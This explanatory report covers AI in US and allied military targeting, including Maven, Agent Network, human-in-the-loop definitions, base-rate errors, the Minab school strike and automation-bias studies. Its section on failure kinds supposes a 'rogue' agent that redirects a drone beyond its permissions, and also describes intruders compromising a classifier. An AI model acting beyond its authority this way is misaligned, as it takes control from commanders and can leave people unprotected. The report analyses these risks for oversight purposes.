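# Autonomous AI in military intelligence, command and communications: uses, dependence and risks

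## What does it mean for AI to run intelligence, command or communications?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is best known for its use in weapons. Armed forces also use it in intelligence, which gathers and interprets information about an enemy; in command and control, the process by which a commander learns the situation, decides, gives orders and follows their execution; and in communications, which carry reports to commanders and orders to their forces. Software has done some of this work for decades. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Software can now also do much of the reading, comparing and drafting that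 once required a headquarters full of staff officers.

A claim that AI "runs" intelligence, command or communications may describe a minor role or a major one. In an intelligence office, it could refer to a program that sorts photographs or one that chooses which valley the drones will watch tomorrow. Following a single report along the chain helps show what people still do at each point.

### From a sensor to a firing unit

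Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and the truck may be carrying a rocket launcher. Most of the video shows empty road, but software can sort it so that an intelligence analyst sees only the frames with vehicles. She then has to judge what the truck is by comparing the frame with radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic and last week's reports. Software can also fetch the related records and suggest an answer, such as "probable launcher, high confidence."

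Her finding goes to a headquarters, where staff ask whether the truck is a lawful target, what stands near it, how it ranks against other targets and which artillery battery can reach it. Deciding whether the target is lawful takes judgement, but choosing a battery is closer to arithmetic, and software can recommend one in seconds. The commander decides, and the order goes to the battery as a formatted message, which software can write and send. The crew fires, and the drone's camera then shows what happened.

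*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an older division of automation into four stages that closely fit this chain: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A force can automate one stage heavily without automating the next.

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or drafts while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions for such a system: ingesting data, generating insights for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing its picture with others and connecting directly to existing military systems. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for this work, already passes the target information and the fire order to the artillery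 unit once a person approves. So in the case of the truck, software can sort, recommend and transmit today, while the formal decision stays with a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that users can redesign the workflow to suit the commander, which suggests that where the approval step falls depends partly on the system's settings.

Every step in the chain relies on communications. Software can redact a report to fit the recipient's clearance, or choose what to send first to a unit with little bandwidth. The Pentagon is starting a pilot that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The Pentagon's Project Spectrum Strike automates the coordination and approval of federal radio frequencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets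 Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Neither program picks targets, but if a filter holds back the frame with the truck because the connection is slow, the commander decides without seeing it and may never learn that it existed.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

Three kinds of software do most of this work, and the word "AI" hides large differences between them.

An image classifier learns from many labelled pictures and then assigns a label, usually with a score, to a new one. It can label the truck as a launcher, but it can't explain why a launcher would be there. It may also do badly on a vehicle or landscape unlike those in its training pictures.

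A language model learns to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text, which lets it summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. It can turn an analyst's notes into a paragraph for the commander, or the commander's decision into an order. Its writing is just as fluent when the content is false. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that decision-support systems built on frontier models work faster and at greater scale than human analysts, and are becoming more autonomous.

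An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without approval of each step. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, which interprets and reasons, from the agent, which is the model plus memory, tools and a control loop that keeps it working. The deployed system includes several agents, their operators and the organisation around them. An agent tasked with finding launchers in a sector might search the radar records, ask for another drone pass, compare the results, draft strike options and keep notes for the next shift. The agent chooses where to look, which Richard and colleagues regard as a transfer of decision rights, because the sources it queries determine what the commander has to reason with.

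Military AI agents range from office assistants to systems that help select targets. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) offers all three million of its personnel a tool for building assistants that write after-action reports or analyse financial data, according to its *Launch of Agent Designer*. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported that the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and give commanders targeting options "within seconds". This is the Pentagon's promise, and no public measured results support it yet.

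### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe decision-making as a loop because commanders repeat its steps, which the American colonel John Boyd named observe, orient, decide and act. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses "the loop" to mean a decision-making process in general. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and the system acts unless they intervene.

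US weapons policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, and an operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with "human in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with "human on the loop".

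These labels depend as much on how people use a machine as on what it can do. According to Just Security, the arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, so the drone could do more on its own than its users allowed.

A single system can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, gives one agent four sets of permissions. For administrative work, it may query and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely. For strategic work, it may only produce analyses and scenarios. At the level of a theatre of operations, it may propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical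 level, it may raise alerts and make suggestions, while people keep direct control of anything that affects a weapon. In the truck example, the same software might discard empty frames unsupervised, reorder messages under supervision and wait for a signature before sending the fire order. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on the task.

Official statements often omit that detail. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that US policy contains no general requirement for a human in the loop; the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also exempts systems that are not weapons, so on its wording it does not cover an agent that only drafts target lists. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to a human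 on the loop. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes future systems and the official was speaking about the present. How much the official's assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

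Formal approval is also weak evidence of careful review. A person who must sign may approve whatever the system produces because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt.

### When use becomes dependence

A force depends on an AI system when it cannot do a task adequately, or soon enough, without that system. A force can use AI every day without depending on it. Three tests help to distinguish dependence from regular use.

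Maven gives a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the first experiment by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to August 2020 and Maven's central place in the corps's targeting to 2022, so a willing user needed about two years. Getting access to data may be harder than buying the software. When they studied two other tasks, ammunition resupply and the planning of air strikes, they found that data access was the main obstacle, because much of the data was in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. A new supplier would probably have to rebuild many of the connections to that data.

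One question is whether a practised fallback exists, meaning another way to do the task when the system is lost or distrusted. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people with Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison indicates how many trained people the old method would need, though it does not prove that the army has given up the other 1,980 posts. A written manual would not be enough without those people. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, an essay by an army reserve officer, supports smaller staffs because large command posts are easy targets for missiles and drones. That reason is sound, but smaller staffs also leave fewer people who could take over by hand.

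Planning a day of air strikes now takes the US military 72 hours. If AI shortened that cycle and commanders built their campaigns around the shorter one, plans that took 72 hours might come too late to be useful, even if the military still had all its human planners. A fallback also doesn't help if the fault that disables the main system disables the fallback too, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, two rival planning tools that run in the same data centre could both be lost in a single outage.

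The most important test is whether users can tell that the output is wrong. The other two depend on somebody noticing a problem, since staff will not switch to even an excellent fallback while the screen looks normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI systems can produce false or misleading information in ways that are often hard to detect.

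### Four kinds of failure

The Pentagon's directive uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, with causes ranging from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. That broad definition suits a rule about designing safe weapons, but a commander who has to respond to a failure needs finer distinctions.

An honest error is a wrong result from a system or staff that is under rightful control and working toward its assigned goal. NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows that large human staffs make such errors too. An AI classifier would make one if it mistook the launcher for a timber lorry.

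An outage occurs when the system, or the link to it, stops working. Outages are a constant danger in a contested environment, meaning one where an enemy jams, hacks or destroys communications. For example, if a drone films a launcher but jamming cuts the link, the headquarters is still looking at an hour-old picture.

A system is compromised when someone other than its rightful user can read, bias, disable or steer it. For example, an intruder might alter a classifier so that one model of launcher always scores too low to reach the analyst.

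An AI system goes rogue when it exceeds its authority and no outsider is steering it. Suppose an agent is ordered to keep the picture of the sector complete but may only request drone flights. It redirects the drone without asking, to fill a gap elsewhere, and nobody films the trees. The agent can do this without malice. Richard and colleagues observe that the limits of an agent's authority are often ambiguous when people give it a high-level goal.

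In all four cases, the commander at first sees a map with no launcher on it, which is also what the map would show if the enemy had withdrawn. A capable intruder will try to make a compromise look like an ordinary error. Repeating the task may not reveal the cause, because small variations build up over an agent's many steps and, as Richard and colleagues explain, identical starting inputs can lead to substantially different outputs. If the fault does not recur, it may have happened by chance, or an intruder may have caused it and then stopped.

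The remedies, however, differ. Staff can correct an honest error and keep using the system. In an outage, they switch to the fallback. After a compromise, they should disconnect the system and suspect whatever else the intruder could reach. With a rogue agent, they need to withdraw its permissions and check what it has already set in motion. A commander who mistakes a compromise for an honest error leaves the enemy inside the system, while the opposite mistake means losing a working tool in the middle of a battle. Finding the true cause takes an audit, in which someone other than the operator examines what the system does, did and would do, and there is rarely time for that during a battle.

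### What "imperial" means

An imperial power, in the descriptive sense, is a state that commands distant forces and governs or directs other peoples and allies. The term covers formal colonies and looser arrangements in which a strong state directs the forces of weaker ones. Distance lengthens the chain from sensor to gun. The drone, the analyst and the commander may be on three continents, and the artillery battery may belong to another country.

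AI is entering chains of this kind. The Pentagon is developing Agent Network with its regional commands for the Pacific and Latin America, among others. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical coalition in which each ally's AI system sends plain-language summaries to a central one, although the allies have different rules for using force and sharing secrets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that software automatically apply US release rules to the daily orders for an air campaign and produce a separate version, which partner nations would follow.

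## How does AI turn sensor data into targets and orders?

The US armed forces now use one product, the Maven Smart System, for most of the steps between a drone filming a truck and a battery firing on it. Much of the public information about the system comes from the people who build, buy or command it, so it includes more about the system's speed than its mistakes.

### From drone video to a command platform

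During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to this kind of analysis. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir stepped in, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

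Automating object recognition removed only part of the work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figure is a recollection, not a measurement, but it helps explain why a project to recognise vehicles became one to connect databases. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System with a group of technology companies in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Project Maven continues as the wider program, and its image-recognition models provide one of the feeds into the Smart System.

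On 9 March 2026, the tenth day of the US war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The memo also put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of the whole system. Since 2022 that office had paid for the licences and run the text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had handled the image models. Feinberg also moved the job of authorising official from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. The Pentagon declined to explain how the handover would work, citing operations security. A former senior defence official disputed that reason, pointing out that the department publishes daily videos of its strikes.

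Feinberg's deadline for the change was 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days earlier, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as directed by the memo, without saying it was finished. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Army colonel Molly Solsbury took over as program director in the summer, although some sources questioned the effort's early impact.

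### One target, step by step

Maven starts with data feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. The sources include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Many of the sensors use their own data formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.

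Next, image classifiers draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. For the truck, she would see a yellow box among the trees and decide whether the label "launcher" is right.

Fusion puts everything on one map. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推動智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese army's newspaper, says the software aligns the feeds in space and time, removes duplicates and corrects conflicts between them. The truck may appear as a radar return, a patch of heat and a radio signal, and the software has to determine whether these come from one vehicle or three. It also attaches old records to new sightings. If a database lists the clearing as a missile site, that entry will affect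 how everyone interprets the yellow box.

Staff then need to know which targets matter most. Language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency told Manson. They can also help an analyst interpret what the enemy intends. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, lists "target management" among Maven's functions but doesn't say how the system ranks targets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it favours the most dangerous targets or those with the most data.

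Matching a weapon to the target is better documented. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft or battery and a munition, and the user compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a talk that in Iran, Maven also drafted courses of action that included the direction of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

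Users approve a target and issue the order on the same screen. Stanley has said that the older process took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand; Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes him as saying "six, eight, ten". DefenseScoop (2026) describes the time from sensor to weapon falling from hours to minutes or less. Much of that improvement comes from removing the handovers between systems, but each handover also gave another person a chance to question why a target was on the list.

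After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensors. CSIS describes only a person monitoring the effects, but the Chinese article, relying on foreign press reports, says Maven automated damage assessment and the planning of second strikes in Iran. A force also uses damage assessment to learn whether its detections were right, but the assessment can repeat the original mistake, because a burnt-out timber lorry may look much like a burnt-out launcher from above.

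### How much Maven does, and what the figures leave out

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000. His figures are plausible. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would give about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September. The U.S. Army's standard operator course for Maven lasts eight hours, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

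At the same conference as Mazol, Stanley said Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. More than 1,000 of them were struck in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before Maven. Neither strike count shows how many of the targets Maven found. Some had been on military lists for years before the war, and Maven may have sorted them and assigned weapons rather than found them. The Decoder repeats reports that Claude, working inside Maven, "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". That is also roughly the number of targets struck that day, so someone may have reported a count of strikes as a count of suggestions.

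Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whom Tom's Hardware identifies as director of the geospatial agency, claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That would be 24,000 a day, about 70 times the average rate of strikes in Iran. If the claim is right, aircraft, munitions and human review now limit an air campaign, rather than the ability to find targets. At that rate, a cell of 20 people, the size the XVIII Airborne Corps used in its exercises, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each recommendation if nobody took a break.

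No official has given an error rate for any of these numbers. The public doesn't know how many yellow boxes were wrong, how many recommendations officers rejected, or how many of the 13,000 targets were misidentified. Even a 1 percent error rate among those targets would mean 130 mistakes.

The closest thing to a measurement of Maven's accuracy is Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS says that Maven's performance has since improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no newer accuracy figure. A single figure would be of limited use because it combines missed targets with false ones, which have different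 consequences. A missed launcher may fire on friendly troops, and a civilian lorry mistaken for a launcher may be attacked.

### Why a very accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a classifier that performs far better than those 2024 figures searches a region containing 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 99 percent of the real launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9 percent of the other objects (its specificity).

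The classifier finds 99 of the 100 launchers, but it also raises a false alert for one in a thousand of the 999,900 other objects, or about 1,000 in total. The analyst therefore gets roughly 1,099 alerts, of which 99, or 9 percent, are right. Launchers are so rare that even a classifier with a tiny error rate on other objects produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of objects that are launchers.

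In general, if *p* is the base rate, the share of alerts that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Searching where launchers are more likely to be raises *p*. If intelligence narrows the search to 10,000 objects that still include all 100 launchers, the same classifier gives 99 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 91 percent of its alerts are correct. Good analysts did this before AI by working out where a launcher could hide and looking there.

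The other remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose radar has the same sensitivity and specificity as the camera, and the system raises an alert only when both detect a launcher. Radar confirms 98 of the 99 real launchers and only about one of the 1,000 false ones. Then 99 percent of the alerts are right, but the system misses one more launcher.

| Rule for an alert | Real launchers flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
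|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Camera and an equally good, independent radar agree | 98 | about 1 | 99% |
| Camera and a weaker, independent sensor agree (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 89 | about 50 | 64% |
| Camera and radar agree, but half of the camera's false alerts also fool the radar | 98 | about 500 | 16% |

The improvement depends on the sensors' errors being independent, meaning that when one sensor mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the other is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. Adding a fairly poor sensor with independent errors therefore helps much more than adding an excellent one if a metal decoy of the right shape fools both it and the first sensor. An enemy who knows which sensors are in use will build decoys that fool both.

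Fusion makes it hard to see whether sources are independent. If three of the five feeds on a screen take their label from the same database entry, those three are closer to one source, but the screen still appears to show five.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but has not published the findings, so most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and from outlets that repeated the story.

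The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. It also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with the 2017 and 2018 pictures, unless the staff had a poorer image or misread a good one.

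The order for an overwhelming first assault left little time to catch the mistake. In earlier wars, staff could take hours to check a proposed target list, but before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

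Officials found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. These accounts can both be true, since the staff may have expected Maven to make a check that Palantir never promised, which would be a clear case of automation bias.

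Public reporting does not establish that AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further and called the early speculation about AI wrong. Later accounts support Semafor on where the error began, since people had left a bad entry in a database for years. But they weaken the idea that AI was irrelevant, because software that shortened the review also left less time in which somebody might have opened a newer photograph.

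A commercial satellite picture, an independent second source in the sense of the launcher example, would have contradicted the database. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already found some anomalies. The function should help where two records disagree, but it can't flag a disagreement with records in a system it can't read, which is where the 2019 remarks were.

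A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House rejected the Human Rights Council's work. The Pentagon has not released its own report. Members of Congress say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that the command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources as saying that officials in October intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion.

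### Reports without an author, and agents that never stop looking

Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". He meant a standard report that software writes and distributes with "no human hands" involved. Such a report would bypass the analyst who, in the truck example, looks at the yellow box and identifies the object as a truck.

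It is unclear whether the product arrived on time. The Pentagon didn't mention it when announcing Agent Network that June, and neither does Harper's account of what Mazol and Stanley said about Maven in September. It may still have arrived on time, since an intelligence product can enter service without a press release. But the product Whitworth promised should not count as a fielded capability until somebody reports receiving it.

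In demonstrations of Maven, a user picks out a detection and works through the options. Agent Network, which is meant to give commanders target options within seconds, would use AI agents that keep searching and bring options to the commander unasked. The Pentagon's digital office leads the project, Palantir supplies the command-and-control platform, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies the software that coordinates the agents.

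The Department of War says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The agents would still influence the decision, because a commander can't pick an option they leave out. The department also promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so units may be using the tool while testers are still learning how it fails.

Defense One quotes a more basic doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the fragment of text that it reads or writes. Sikka argues that when a task needs more computation than this, the model will still give an answer, and it will be wrong. The argument applies most strongly to a model that replies in one go. An agent can work in many steps and pass calculations to an ordinary program, so the limit on one step need not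 limit the whole system. Still, the argument is a reason to use conventional software to calculate ranges and flight times, and to keep the language model for reading and drafting.

The practical objection, that agents are difficult to oversee, is harder to answer. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent with no record of its actions and no person responsible for the decision. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program was enthusiastic about agents but acknowledged that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. According to Defense One, governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

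Many of those agents come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, which is distinct from the targeting systems. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The dispute that led the Pentagon to order Claude out of its other systems also kept it off the portal. The three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials say ChatGPT's uses are planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

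The GenAI.mil portal had over 1.2 million users by April, an official said. *Agent Network*, an article from the trade group Potomac Officers Club, reports that staff built more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in the first five weeks after they got a tool for building them, for jobs from drafting reports to analysing images. It attributes the number to an unnamed Pentagon source. This use does not make GenAI.mil part of the chain that leads to a strike, but an unclassified summary written there can still reach a planner, who may not know that an agent wrote it.

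### What other armed forces have

NATO acquired its version of Maven in March 2025 and declared it fully operational on 22 June 2026, with security accreditation for classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who directs the work at NATO's military headquarters, said the accreditation covers "everything, including exercises, missions and activities". These approvals mean that the system met the headquarters' requirements and may be used, but they don't show how it performs against an enemy who is jamming it.

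The US Army is developing a system similar to Maven, called Next Generation Command and Control, for its own formations. Israel has used similar systems, called Lavender and Gospel, to propose targets in Gaza. There is less public evidence about America's main rivals, and most of it is second-hand.

Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feed the data they collect into AI platforms called Platform-GNS and Avtomat, according to CSIS research summarised by Tom's Hardware. The figure is close to the American average in Iran, but the two measure different things. Russia's figure counts targets hit by drones, and a pilot watching a video screen can hit a vehicle without any AI. It is unclear from the summary whether the platforms choose targets or only store the results.

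Ukraine received target coordinates through Maven in 2022. The evidence about its own industry concerns a different step, in which software on the drone tries to recognise a target. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says in Livingstone's article that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He knows the product and the battlefield, but his figure is an estimate, not a test result. According to the article, Ukrainian drone companies also consider the risk of hitting a place like the Minab school too high.

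The best public evidence for China comes from its military's procurement requests. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of them and found demand for AI to support decisions, counter American naval forces and manipulate information, Tom's Hardware reports. The requests show what the military wants, but not whether any of it was delivered or worked.

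The Chinese army newspaper's article on Maven shows where Chinese officers think the American system is weak, though it doesn't discuss China's own systems. The article says Maven's recognition gets worse under heavy jamming, among buildings and against camouflage and decoys. It also says that Maven keeps a great deal of secret data in one place, that it may give commanders more information than they can absorb in a fast battle, and that allies' data laws make the links between countries fragile. An official newspaper has reasons to play up an opponent's problems, but its point about recognition agrees with the Pentagon's own figures for bad conditions and with what Matviyuk says about camouflage.

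## Do the people in charge still decide?

The Pentagon says the people in charge still decide, at least for what one official called "critical operational decisions". A person approves the targets that Maven recommends, but that approval is a decision only if the person had time to check the recommendation and would have refused a bad one.

### How long a review lasts

The figure of 72 seconds per recommendation combines two separate claims, Vice Admiral Whitworth's about Maven's output and the XVIII Airborne Corps's about the size of its targeting cell. Nobody has reported a 20-person cell receiving 1,000 recommendations an hour, so the figure is only an illustration.

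The number of strikes in Iran suggests less of a rush. If 20 people had worked around the clock on the thousand or so targets of the first day, each target could have had about 29 minutes of one person's time. Over the 38 days, the average would have been about 84 minutes. Central Command presumably had more than 20 people, but they also had to look at the recommendations they rejected. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people did this work or how many recommendations they rejected.

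The illustration still shows what happens when software produces recommendations faster than people can review them. In 72 seconds an officer can read the label, look at the picture and press a button. She probably can't find a newer photograph or ask another office what the building is used for. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 20 people can finish 120 an hour. Faced with 1,000 recommendations, they must either leave 880 waiting after an hour or check most of them badly, and a commander who wants a fast campaign will not want the delay.

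### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Gospel, a system that recommended buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

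According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

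Outside researchers also disagree about the 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later press reporting and conclude that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) relies on other media investigations, which found that analysts did too little to corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because they were under immense pressure to approve them quickly.

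The length of the reviews therefore remains in dispute. But if Kahn and her co-authors are right about the confidence levels, people did decide, mostly in advance. A commander who accepts a list that is 90 percent accurate decides about thousands of people at once, and this may leave little to decide for the analyst who later approves a single name.

### What the experiments measured

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Staff made an error of omission when they expected Maven to flag the outdated record of the school at Minab.

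In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people defer to advice in a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden.

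In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst and whether its answer was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with an adviser. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants also switched more often when the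 aircraft was harder to see. When the researchers described the adviser as well tested, participants followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm.

These results are better evidence of who gives way than of who is wrong to do so, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who do barely better than guessing should probably listen to a well-tested adviser.

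Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these 236 with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and the researchers describe their trust in the algorithm as better calibrated.

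West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped. The academy may also attract people who are harder to sway, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. In any case, a cadet answering a 12-minute survey is under much less pressure than an officer on the first night of a war, who has a superior waiting and has perhaps seen the software be right 200 times that day.

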